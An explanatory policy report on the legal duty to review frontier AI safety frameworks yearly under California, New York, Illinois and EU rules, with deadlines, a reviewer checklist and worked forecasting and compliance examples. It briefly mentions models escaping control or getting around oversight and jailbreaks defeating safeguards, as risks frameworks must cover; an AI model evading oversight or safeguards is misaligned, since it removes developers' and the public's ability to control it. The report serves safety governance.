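# Yearly reviews of frontier AI safety frameworks: what the law requires and what a fixed interval catches

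## What a safety framework is and how the yearly review became a duty

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds highly capable AI models sets out how it will find, measure and limit their most severe risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, began publishing such documents voluntarily in 2023 and 2024. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have made them compulsory for the largest developers. In Europe, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments they can use to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, take on much the same duty. The document is called a "frontier AI framework" in the state laws and a "Safety and Security Framework" in the Code. In this report, "safety framework" covers both.

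All four regimes also require the developer to review its framework about once a year. The state laws set out this requirement in a single sentence. Earlier bills had a longer version of that sentence, and the missing words affect how much a developer has to do.

The frameworks deal with a narrow range of harms. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The EU's term, systemic risk, is wider. It covers risks that arise from the capabilities of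 the most advanced general-purpose models and have a significant effect on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

### What the document contains

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core section of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, requires a framework to cover ten topics. One is how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. Three others cover a sequence of steps. The developer first defines capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could contribute to a catastrophe. For example, a threshold might be that a model can give someone with basic laboratory training enough help to produce a dangerous pathogen. The developer then assesses whether each model has crossed a threshold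 and, if it has, applies mitigations, such as filters on dangerous requests or limits on who may use the model. Before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company, the developer reviews the assessments and decides whether the mitigations are adequate.

The remaining topics support that chain. Security covers protecting unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Governance covers the internal arrangements for making sure staff follow the framework. The developer must also describe how it uses outside evaluators, how it responds to critical safety incidents, and how it manages the risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Finally, it must explain how it will revisit and update the framework, including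 any criteria that trigger an update.

Legislators left the content of safety frameworks to the companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis, called the bill's approach "very light-touch" because it sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. So, unlike in a yearly fire inspection, the developer writes the thresholds and decides at each review whether to tighten, loosen or keep them.

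Three other things are easy to confuse with the framework.

- The assessment of a single model applies the framework to that model at one point in time. A developer may test a model in May, find it below every threshold and release it, and never examine whether the thresholds are in the right place.
- A transparency report is the public account of one model, which the developer publishes when it releases the model. It gives such things as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Developers often put all this in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. A company could publish a dozen such reports in a year and still owe a review of the framework behind them.
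- In an outside audit, an independent party checks whether the developer did what it had to do. The yearly review is the developer's own work. Of the three states only Illinois requires an audit as well.

SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework every year, but a developer that finds nothing to change has nothing new to publish. Commentators sometimes blur this distinction. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, describes the duty as publishing "an annual" framework.

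### From company policy to statute

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in France. No regulator could enforce these frameworks or commitments. New York's legislators later gave their reasons for acting in the findings of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. They accepted that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but found that not all developers were disclosing enough, or consistently. Alex Bores, the assemblymember who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, had told CNBC that the bill only put the companies' existing commitments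 into law, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*.

The first serious attempt to do that was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), by Senator Scott Wiener, which both houses passed in August 2024. A developer would have needed a "safety and security protocol" before it began to train a covered model, broadly one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. The bill would have imposed four yearly duties: a review of the protocol, a broader re-evaluation of the developer's procedures and safeguards, an independent audit, and a signed statement of compliance. In that statement, a senior officer would have had to assess the risk that the company could follow its protocol and still fail to prevent a critical harm. The laws California and New York later enacted have no equivalent requirement.

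Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting mainly that the bill singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. He also wrote in his veto message, reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that any effective regulation "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". He then commissioned a working group, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to study how the state should regulate frontier models. The group reported in June 2025.

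Meanwhile, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6453*, the first version of the RAISE Act, followed SB 1047 closely and included both a yearly review and a yearly outside audit. Legislators removed the audit before passage but kept the review. The state Senate approved the bill on 12 June 2025, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. A month later, the European Commission published the Code of Practice, which also included a yearly review.

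Wiener's second bill, SB 53, was similarly weakened. By the committee hearing of 11 September 2025, it had lost an audit requirement that would have begun in 2030, and its maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. Its "safety and security protocols" had also become "frontier AI frameworks". The yearly review was added late, and the committee's staff listed it among the recent amendments and described it in one sentence. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

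Other states then copied the clause. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless legislators replaced its whole text with California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) recounts. She and Bores reached a compromise, under which Hochul signed the June text in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would pass a second bill to rewrite it. She signed that bill, S. 8828, in March 2026. It keeps some New York features, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but much of it is California's law. Illinois came third, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The review sentence in the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, the version that one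 chamber had passed, matches California's word for word.

On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to meet all three states' requirements, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). If other companies do the same, each company's framework will have to satisfy three laws, and a sentence in California's law will set the minimum for reviewing it.

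### What the review was for

The earlier bills specified what the review had to consider. SB 1047 required the developer to take account of "any changes to the capabilities of the covered model" and of best practice in the industry. The RAISE Act as passed in June 2025, preserved in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), has the same phrase with "their frontier models" in place of "the covered model". The laws since enacted require a large developer to "review and, as appropriate, update its frontier AI framework at least once per ...", but that clause doesn't specify what the developer should look for.

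| Text | What the review must account for | When the developer must change the document |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (passed August 2024, vetoed) | Changes in the model's capabilities and in industry best practice | "If necessary" |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | The same, for all the developer's frontier models | "If necessary" |
| SB 53, the RAISE amendment and SB 315 | No stated purpose | "As appropriate" |

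Both final laws omit the phrase. The text that Hochul signed in December contained it, but New York's legislators repealed that text through S. 8828 and put a new article in its place. In California, the phrase was in a bill that died, and the late amendments to SB 53 used a newly written sentence without it.

If a developer released a far more capable model after its last review, then used the next review only to check the framework for outdated job titles and broken links, it would have breached the plain wording of SB 1047 or the June RAISE text. Under the present laws, the attorney general would have to argue that such a check is not a "review" at all. A court might well agree, but that argument is harder to make.

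The earlier bills also set a standard that a reviewer could measure the document against. An SB 1047 protocol had to specify protections that would, if they worked as planned, satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care against critical harm. In court, a judge could consider whether a developer's protocol was worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models. The June RAISE text required protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk. A reviewer could therefore ask whether the protocol still met the standard, given what the models could now do. New York's S. 8828 defined a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", with no required level of safety. MultiState points out that the rewrite also removed the ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. These cuts probably weaken the review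 more than the missing phrase does.

The shorter sentence may be better, because a developer could have satisfied the old wording by looking only at capabilities and best practice, without asking whether its staff had followed the protocol or what it could learn from a recent incident. The word "review" alone has no such limit. Parts of the old purpose also survive elsewhere in the statute, which requires the framework to cover best practices, thresholds and any criteria that trigger updates. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so a company that lists a jump in capabilities as a trigger must act on one. A court deciding what "as appropriate" means could look to the findings in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), where legislators tied collective safety to developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. SB 53 also requires a developer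 that materially modifies its framework to publish its reasons along with the new text, whereas SB 1047 would have required only an updated copy.

The change makes little difference to a company that intends to review its framework properly, but it lowers the minimum for one that wants to do as little as possible. The EU Code is stricter because a signatory must examine both whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed it.

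Legislators changed a great deal between SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 315, but they kept the review interval at one year. The state laws no longer give the review a purpose, so they specify little about it beyond the deadline. Leading developers now release new or substantially changed frontier models almost every month. A framework that suits a company's models at one review may have to cover several more before the next, so what does a yearly deadline accomplish?

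## Who owes a yearly review, and by what date

A company can usually tell whether it owes a yearly review. The due date is harder to determine, because the three state laws don't specify when the year starts, and the EU Code's starting point suits a company with only one model.

### Which companies owe a review

California, New York and Illinois require only large frontier developers to review their frameworks. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), found the three laws' thresholds "materially identical". Only a few companies may meet them now, but the number could rise rapidly by 2030, according to KPMG's *State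 AI Safety Laws* (2026).

Because the revenue test looks back one calendar year, a company's status can change every 1 January. Suppose a company has trained a model above the compute threshold and earned $450 million in 2025 and $600 million in 2026. It owes no framework in California during 2026, but it must have one in both California and New York from 1 January 2027. None of the three laws' framework sections gives a newly large company time to prepare one. (Illinois allows ninety days, but only for the audit.)

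Under the affiliates rule, a laboratory with no revenue of its own counts as large if a parent company with billions in sales controls it. An independent start-up that has raised billions from investors but sold little does not have to do a yearly review, however capable its model, though it must still publish a transparency report when it releases the model.

The law firm Crowell & Moring concludes that the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, wherever it is based, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world. The thresholds may also change, since the California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and may recommend changes, according to National Law Review.

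Some summaries give New York different thresholds. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York adds a test of $100 million in compute costs and sets the harm threshold at 100 people, not 50. Those figures probably come from the text that New York's legislators replaced in March 2026.

The European duty falls on a different group. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) limits its safety and security chapter to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and only signatories take on its commitments. The Code has no revenue test, although it allows small and medium-sized companies to comply in simpler ways. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. The independent start-up in the example above would therefore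 owe a review in Europe if it had signed the Code.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that declines must still meet the AI Act's obligations and find another way to show that it does. A signatory can point to the Code, though following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | Business and Professions Code § 22757.12(b)(1) | General Business Law § 1421(2)(a) | Public Act 104-0538, § 10(b)(1) | Measure 1.3, safety and security chapter |
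| Who owes the review | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Signatories that provide models with systemic risk |
| Operative words | "review and, as appropriate, update", "at least once per year" | Same as California | Same as California | Assess the framework "every 12 months", or sooner on reasonable grounds |
| When the clock starts | No starting point in the text | No starting point in the text | No starting point in the text | On "placing of the model on the market" |
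| First effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028, on the better reading | 2 August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for these models began |
| Legal force | Statute | Statute | Statute | Voluntary code that signatories use to show compliance with the AI Act |

### 2027 or 2028 in Illinois

Two law firms give different start dates for the Illinois law. Cooley (2026) gives a single date, 1 January 2028. Wilson Sonsini says most provisions start in January 2027 and the framework and audit provisions start a year later. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, supports Wilson Sonsini's account.

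Section 99 puts the Act into force on 1 January 2027, so any provision without its own date starts then, including the duties to publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. Section 10(a), which requires a company to write, publish and follow a framework, applies from 1 January 2028, as does the audit requirement.

It is unclear when the yearly review requirement starts, because section 10(b)(1) has no date of its own. Taken alone, the requirement would start in January 2027. The section requires a company to review "its frontier AI framework", which the Act defines as documented protocols for dealing with catastrophic risk, whether or not Illinois required the company to write them. Read literally, the Act would therefore require a company that already has a framework for California to review it in 2027, a year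 before Illinois requires the company to have one.

"Its frontier AI framework" more plausibly means the document that section 10(a) requires, so the review duty would begin with the framework in January 2028. Latham & Watkins and Levi et al. both describe the yearly review as part of the framework duty that starts then. The choice of reading has little practical effect, because California and New York will both require a review in 2027.

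From January 2027, a large developer's transparency reports in Illinois must summarise risk assessments conducted under its framework, although Illinois won't yet require a framework. Companies will presumably use the one they wrote for California. They must also file a disclosure statement with Illinois's emergency management agency and renew it every year. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so filing it doesn't count towards the review duty.

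Illinois may also let some companies avoid its review. The agency can designate a federal law or guidance document as equivalent to the Act, and a developer that opts to follow that federal standard then counts as complying with the Act to the extent that it meets the standard. The conditions for designation concern incident reporting, catastrophic risk and outside audits, but not a yearly review of the framework, so a company could argue that a federal standard replaces the review even if it doesn't require one. Wilson Sonsini points out that the equivalent provisions in California and New York cover only incident reporting.

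Congress could change the dates in all three states. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes a draft bill, known as Trahan-Obernolte, that would turn the states' common template into a single federal framework and override other state law. For now, companies have to plan around the state dates.

### What "once per year" means

"At least once per year" could mean once in each calendar year, or that no more than twelve months may pass between reviews. Neither California's section 22757.12 nor its New York counterpart, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements*, defines "year". A company that reviewed its framework on 2 January 2026 and again on 31 December 2027 would have done one review in each calendar year, almost two years apart. On the twelve-month reading, the second review would have been late from January 2027.

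The wording of the state laws supports both a rolling-year and a calendar-year reading. The legislators wrote "calendar year" in the revenue test but not in the review requirement, which suggests a rolling year. However, they also wrote "every three months" for the internal-use summaries, and they could have written "every twelve months" for the review if they had wanted a fixed interval. A court would probably consult the state's general rules for interpreting statutes, so the answer could differ from state to state.

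The twelve-month reading is probably better, because a duty to review something yearly makes little sense if it allows a gap of almost two years. It is also safer, because a company that never lets more than twelve months pass will complete a review in every calendar year, except possibly the first. Twelve months from 1 January 2026 end on 1 January 2027, a day too late for calendar year 2026, so the safe date for the first review is 31 December 2026.

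Under the twelve-month reading, the year could still run from the day the law took effect, the day the company published its framework, or the day of its last review. For developers that had frameworks before 2026, the earliest sensible start is 1 January 2026, since California imposed no duty to review before then. A company that becomes large later would most naturally count from the date it first had to have a framework.

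### Which launch starts the European clock

Signatories to the EU Code must assess their framework "every 12 months starting from their placing of the model on the market". They must do it sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or their adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. It is unclear which model's release starts the 12 months, because a signatory has one framework for all its models and the leading developers release several a year.

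One possibility is that every yearly review is timed from the company's first launch, regardless of later launches. This fits the Code's order of events, in which a signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. "The model" would then be the one for which the company first needed the framework.

Alternatively, each model could have its own yearly deadline. A company that launched six models in a year would have six deadlines, though a single assessment covering all six models could probably satisfy several of them.

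The reading most favorable to companies is that each launch restarts the twelve-month period. Companies that released a model every few months would then never owe a yearly review, even though they would have the most new models to consider. The Code's rules of interpretation count against this reading. Samwald and colleagues direct signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and they call this especially important because AI is developing quickly.

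For companies that already had models on the European market when the AI Act's duties began in August 2025, Measure 1.3 doesn't specify whether the first year starts from an old launch, from August 2025 or from the date they signed. Unless a later launch restarted the year, a signatory whose first model reached the market in September 2025 owed its first yearly assessment by September 2026, some months before any company owed one in California.

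The rules also differ for unreleased models. The state laws cover a company as soon as it starts training a frontier model, so a developer that keeps its model for internal use still owes a yearly review. In Europe, the twelve months begin only when the developer launches a model.

### A review that changes nothing

In the state laws, "as appropriate" applies to the update, not the review, so a review can end with no change. Summaries often omit this distinction. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) wrote that companies "must update their frameworks at least once a year", and the law firm ZwillGen (2025) wrote that they must "annually update" them. Wilson Sonsini describes a duty to "review or update".

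A company that relied on Carnegie's paraphrase might make a needless token edit every December to show that it had complied, while one that relied on Wilson Sonsini's might wrongly assume that any update, however narrow, replaces the review. The California Legislature's text requires a yearly review of the framework even if the company has already updated it, but doesn't require any changes.

The EU Code also has signatories update their frameworks "as appropriate", but it requires the frameworks to be up to date and at least state-of-the-art. Each framework must also include the company's estimates of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. After twelve months of new releases, some of those estimates will probably be wrong. A European assessment, which must cover both the framework's adequacy and the company's adherence to it, is therefore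 less likely to end with no change.

### One company's calendar

A hypothetical large frontier developer has signed the EU Code. It publishes its framework on 1 January 2026, the day California's law takes effect. It launches one model in the EU on 1 March, revises the framework on 10 April to tighten its threshold for cyberattack capabilities, and launches another model in the EU on 1 June.

The latest date for its next review depends on how one reads each instrument and on whether the April revision counts as a review.

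| Instrument and reading | If the April revision doesn't count | If the April revision counts |
|---|---|---|
| California, calendar year | 31 December 2026 | 31 December 2027 |
| California, twelve months | 1 January 2027 | 10 April 2027 |
| New York, calendar year | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2027 |
| New York, twelve months from the law's start | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois, duty from 2028, calendar year | 31 December 2028 | 31 December 2028 |
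| Illinois, duty from 2028, twelve months | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois, duty from 2027 (the literal reading) | 31 December 2027 or 1 January 2028 | 31 December 2027 or 1 January 2028 |
| EU, first launch starts a single clock | 1 March 2027 | 10 April 2027 |
| EU, each model has its own clock | 1 March and 1 June 2027 | 10 April and 1 June 2027 |
| EU, each launch restarts the clock | 1 June 2027 | 1 June 2027 |

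The April revision makes no difference in New York or Illinois because it came before their laws took effect. The table leaves out a reading that counts New York's twelve months from the company's last review, even if that was before 2027, because a court is unlikely to count months in which the duty didn't exist. Under that reading, the company might be overdue on the day the law began, or on 10 April 2027 if the April revision counted.

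Whether the April revision counts as a yearly review in California depends on what the company did before making it. If staff examined the whole framework and decided that only the cyber threshold needed to change, they reviewed it and updated it as appropriate. If they changed that threshold because the March model had come close to it, and never looked at the rest, they updated the framework without reviewing it. The published text could be the same in both cases, so a company that wants to rely on such a revision should record at the time what it examined.

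Europe's requirements are stricter. The April work would count only if the company had assessed both adequacy and adherence, and had considered how it expected to develop and release models over the following twelve months, including the launch planned for June. Even a full assessment in April might not have been enough until the following spring, because a large jump in capabilities in the June model could be grounds for another one straight away.

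If the April revision counts as a review, the company gains little more than three months under the twelve-month reading of California's law. Under the calendar-year reading, it has met its 2026 obligation, and its next review is not due until 31 December 2027, nearly nineteen months after it launched the June model.

The company could avoid most of these questions by doing one full review each December, starting in 2026, that covers everything the EU Code requires. That would meet every date in the table. In Europe, someone could still argue that the launch anniversary is fixed and that a December assessment doesn't replace the one due on 1 March. That reading is unlikely, because the words "whichever is sooner" in Measure 1.3 suggest that an early assessment takes the place of the yearly one.

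### The first reviews in California

California's first reviews are due on 31 December 2026 or 1 January 2027, depending on how the law is read, for any company that was a large frontier developer when the law took effect. As of late November 2026, no company has missed the deadline. It is hard to tell which companies have finished, because Section 22757.12 doesn't require a developer to notify the state of a review or to announce one that leads to no material change. A company that reviewed its framework in June may look the same as one that hasn't started.

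A new or rewritten framework doesn't prove that a company did a full review either. OpenAI may well have fully reviewed its existing policies while writing the Frontier Governance Framework it released earlier in 2026, but the release alone doesn't prove it, just as the April revision doesn't for the invented company.

California is still deciding how to apply its law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written with a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, describes two choices the state faces at the start of implementation: which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. Companies will therefore carry out their first reviews before the state has settled either question.

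On 18 November, the state also published recommendations for new legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Newsom's office presented them as the next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The recommendations don't change the wording of the review duty or the date of the first review. If legislators adopted safety standards, later reviews could measure a framework against them, which the present law doesn't allow for.

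## Carrying out the review

California gives companies a deadline for their first review but no instructions for carrying it out. The EU Code sets out a procedure, and companies can use it even if they haven't signed the Code. Meta, for example, had announced by July 2025 that it wouldn't sign, according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

### Adequacy and adherence

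The Code divides a framework assessment into two parts. One is adequacy, which Samwald and colleagues define as whether the framework's processes and measures are appropriate for the systemic risks from the company's models. The company must consider how it develops, releases and uses its models now, and how it expects to do so over the next 12 months.

Adherence concerns what the company did. The assessment must cover any departures from the framework since the last assessment, the reasons for them, and any measures the company needs to take to keep following the framework. If these findings point to a risk of future departures, the company must also write a remediation plan.

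A company can do well on one part of the review and badly on the other. Suppose a developer wrote its framework for chatbots and now sells agents that run code on customers' computers for hours at a time. Even if its staff followed every line, the framework would still be inadequate. Another developer could have excellent thresholds but release a model before its testers had finished.

The Code's state-of-the-art requirement sets a standard for assessing whether a framework is adequate, but a reviewer working only under state law has to choose one. A sensible test is whether the company could follow its framework exactly for the next year and still release a model that gives serious help in causing one of the catastrophes the law lists.

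### A checklist from the ten topics

The checklist below follows the California Legislature's ten topics for a framework, in section 22757.12(a). The questions, evidence and signs of failure are suggestions.

| Topic | Question for the reviewer | Evidence to gather | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Standards and best practice | What has changed in the field since the last review, and did the company adopt it or record why not? | New standards, other companies' frameworks | The framework cites old editions of standards |
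| 2. Thresholds | Can the tests still show whether a model is below each threshold? When will a model reach the next one? | Test scores for every model since the last review, forecasts | Every new model passes a test meant to rule danger out |
| 3. Mitigations | Do the safeguards withstand current attacks? | Results of attempts to break them, reports of misuse | Nobody has defined how often a safeguard may fail |
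| 4. Release and internal-use decisions | Did the assessments come before the decision? | Dated test reports, minutes | Managers approved a launch before reading the results |
| 5. Third parties | Did outsiders test the version that the company released? | Evaluators' reports, access logs | Evaluators saw only an early version |
| 6. Updating the framework | Did any of the stated triggers occur, and did the company act? | The list of triggers, set against the year's launches and incidents | A year of major launches set off no trigger |
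| 7. Security of model weights | Can the defences stop the attackers that next year's models will attract? | Simulated break-ins, lists of people with access | Access keeps growing and nobody can explain why |
| 8. Critical safety incidents | How did the company learn of each incident, and how quickly did it respond? | Incident logs, press reports, drills | Journalists found incidents that the company missed |
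| 9. Internal governance | Who can stop a launch, and has that person ever done so? | Organisation charts, interviews | Staff give different answers |
| 10. Internal use | What can the company's models do inside its own systems, and who monitors them? | Permissions, monitoring logs, the summaries sent to the state | The assessments cover only released models |

Topics 2, 3 and 10 need the most work, because a year of new models affects them most.

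A company usually can't measure directly whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so it uses easier tests instead. OpenAI explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that failing some of these tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them doesn't prove that it has. Once every new model passes such a test, it can't distinguish a model just below the threshold from one far above it. The company then needs a harder test, or it must treat the models as having crossed the threshold, as OpenAI says it has done when it couldn't rule that out.

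Vague wording causes a similar problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Most companies defined their thresholds with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much help counts as meaningful. The scores depend on the researchers' judgement and cover only what companies published. A company may have sharper definitions in its internal documents, which the reviewer should ask to see.

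A threshold can also move without anyone editing it. If a company measures how much help a model adds to what is already available, the threshold rises each time a competitor releases a stronger model. OpenAI's current threshold for biological and chemical weapons avoids this by comparing the model with the tools available in 2021. However, when Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, both had clauses that let the company weigh its safeguards against competitors' practices. A reviewer should find out whether the company has relied on such a clause since the last review.

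CSET argues that setting risk tiers in advance stops companies from adjusting their risk tolerance just before a release. The yearly review also lets companies adjust it, so the reviewer should check whether anyone proposed a looser threshold only after a model came close to the old one.

According to Stelling and colleagues, none of the twelve companies set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a 1% limit on the share of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) that succeed. Without such a standard, a reviewer can establish that a filter exists but not that it works well enough. The reviewer should also look at what attackers have learned, because new attacks can weaken a safeguard even if the model stays the same. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for tracking such outside changes.

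The Code requires each model's report to the AI Office to list the foreseeable conditions under which the company's case for releasing the model would no longer hold. A reviewer can collect these lists for all the company's current models and check whether any of the conditions has occurred.

**Internal use.** California requires a framework to address risks from the internal use of models, including but not limited to models getting around oversight. OpenAI's framework applies to released models. It also applies to internal models "in some cases", but only for risks from circumventing oversight. A reviewer might ask whether that leaves out an employee who uses an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack. OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework may cover such a case, but it isn't OpenAI's framework under California law.

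For the first topic, the reviewer can use *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of the twelve companies' published policies by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. Matching competitors is a low standard, though. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that the field has no stable scientific consensus and that new safety practices often conflict with established risk management. The comparison could still reveal a lot. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 51%, while the highest-scoring company, Anthropic, scored 34%.

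### An adequacy example: when will a model reach the threshold?

The reviewer also has to look 12 months ahead. Suppose a company decides that it needs extra safeguards once a model can complete hacking tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The August 2025 version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for companies to adapt, has a similar threshold, which a model reaches when it succeeds at eight-hour cyber tasks half the time.

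The invented company reviews its framework on 31 December 2026. Its best model can complete two-hour tasks, and that length has been doubling every four months. The time left before a model reaches the threshold is:

months left = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current level)

Going from two-hour tasks to the eight-hour threshold takes two doublings, or eight months on this trend, so the company has until the end of August 2027. Its next review is due on 31 December 2027, when the trend would give 16-hour tasks, double the threshold. The company must therefore choose the safeguards in this review and have them ready before the next one.

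Suppose the company releases a model at the end of each quarter. The table shows the length of task each new model could complete if the trend held.

| Release date | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 (this review) | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 31 March 2027 | 3.4 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 30 June 2027 | 5.7 hours | 4 hours |
| 30 September 2027 | 9.5 hours | 5.7 hours |
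| 31 December 2027 (next review) | 16 hours | 8 hours |

The September model would be the first above the threshold, but the company needs some of the safeguards much earlier. Under METR's template, before a company develops a model at this level, it must have security that would stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. Before it releases the model, it must check the identity of users who want the advanced hacking abilities. If the company trains its September model in the spring and its staff use it from the end of June, the security has to be ready by the spring, but the identity checks aren't needed until September.

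With a doubling time of six months, the two doublings take 12 months, and the model reaches the threshold on the day of the next review. Leaving the matter until then would be a mistake, because the company would already be using the December 2027 model internally from the end of September.

The estimate could also easily be wrong by a few months. If the current model can really handle tasks of two and a half hours, the company has only ten months. Errors in this direction are more likely, because testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do. For this reason, OpenAI treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound. The Code requires a safety margin that accounts for both this problem and improvements after the assessment. The trend could instead slow down, and the company would then have paid for its safeguards earlier than necessary.

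Suppose the security work takes six months and the company must finish it before training begins, six months before release. If the company started the work only after the next review, 12 months from now, the earliest safe release of a model above the threshold would be in 24 months. The company could therefore wait only if two doublings took at least that long, which means a doubling time of 12 months or more. The Code requires looking only 12 months ahead, which is too short for safeguards that take a long time to build, so a careful reviewer would look further.

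A single date also gives a false impression of precision. The Code lets companies give these forecasts as ranges or probabilities, provided they explain their assumptions. At the next review, the company should compare this year's forecast with what happened. If models reached each level earlier than it expected, it should move the new forecast earlier and widen the range.

### An adherence example: forty commitments

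To make adherence testable, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that each commitment be turned into controls, specific actions a reviewer can confirm. Suppose a company commits to keeping its safety case, the argument that a model is acceptably safe, accurate after release. The controls could include naming two people to monitor it and holding a meeting about it after each launch. The reviewer would then test a random selection of controls for each objective.

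Their paper concerns outside reviewers, but a company's own staff can use the same method. The choice of evidence matters as much as the sample, because a reviewer who reads only policies will probably conclude that everyone follows them. Organisation charts and board minutes show what the company intended, approval emails show whether people went through the steps, and interviews and system logs show what happened day to day.

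Suppose a company divides its framework into 160 commitments that a reviewer can check, and the reviewer draws 40 at random. The reviewer finds that the company kept 33 and departed from five, and can't reach a verdict on the other two. Homewood and colleagues describe a scale of compliant, partially compliant and noncompliant, which measures how far the company fell short but not how much the failure matters. The reviewer therefore also marks a departure as serious if it could have exposed the public to an untested model or helped someone steal the weights.

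| Commitment | What the reviewer found | Class | Reason | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test each model's hacking ability before wide internal use | Staff used one model for nine days before the tests ended | Noncompliant, serious | The team thought the rule covered only public releases | Block access until the head of testing signs |
| Have outside evaluators test each model before release | Evaluators tested a version two weeks older than the released one | Partially compliant, serious | Engineers kept training the model during the tests | Stop changes during outside tests, or repeat the tests |
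| Check every quarter who can reach the weights | Security staff did three of the four checks | Partially compliant, serious | The person responsible had left | Do the missing check now and name a deputy |
| Record the reasons for each release | The minutes of one meeting record approval but no reasons | Partially compliant, minor | The secretary used an old form | Replace the form |
| Hold an incident drill every year | The company held no drill | Noncompliant, minor | Staff were handling a real incident that week | Hold the drill next month |

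The reason for a lapse affects whether it needs a remediation plan. A real incident got in the way of the drill once, and that may not happen again, so the Code might not require a plan for it. The nine days of early access came from a misunderstanding that would recur with every new model, so the company needs a plan to fix it, with a person responsible and a date.

Five departures in a sample of 40 suggest about 20 in the whole framework, though with a sample this small the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 40. An estimate isn't enough for the Code, which requires the assessment to cover any instances of non-adherence. The reviewer should follow each departure through the rest of the company's work, for example by checking whether staff had early access to other models too, and should search the logs of exceptions and complaints.

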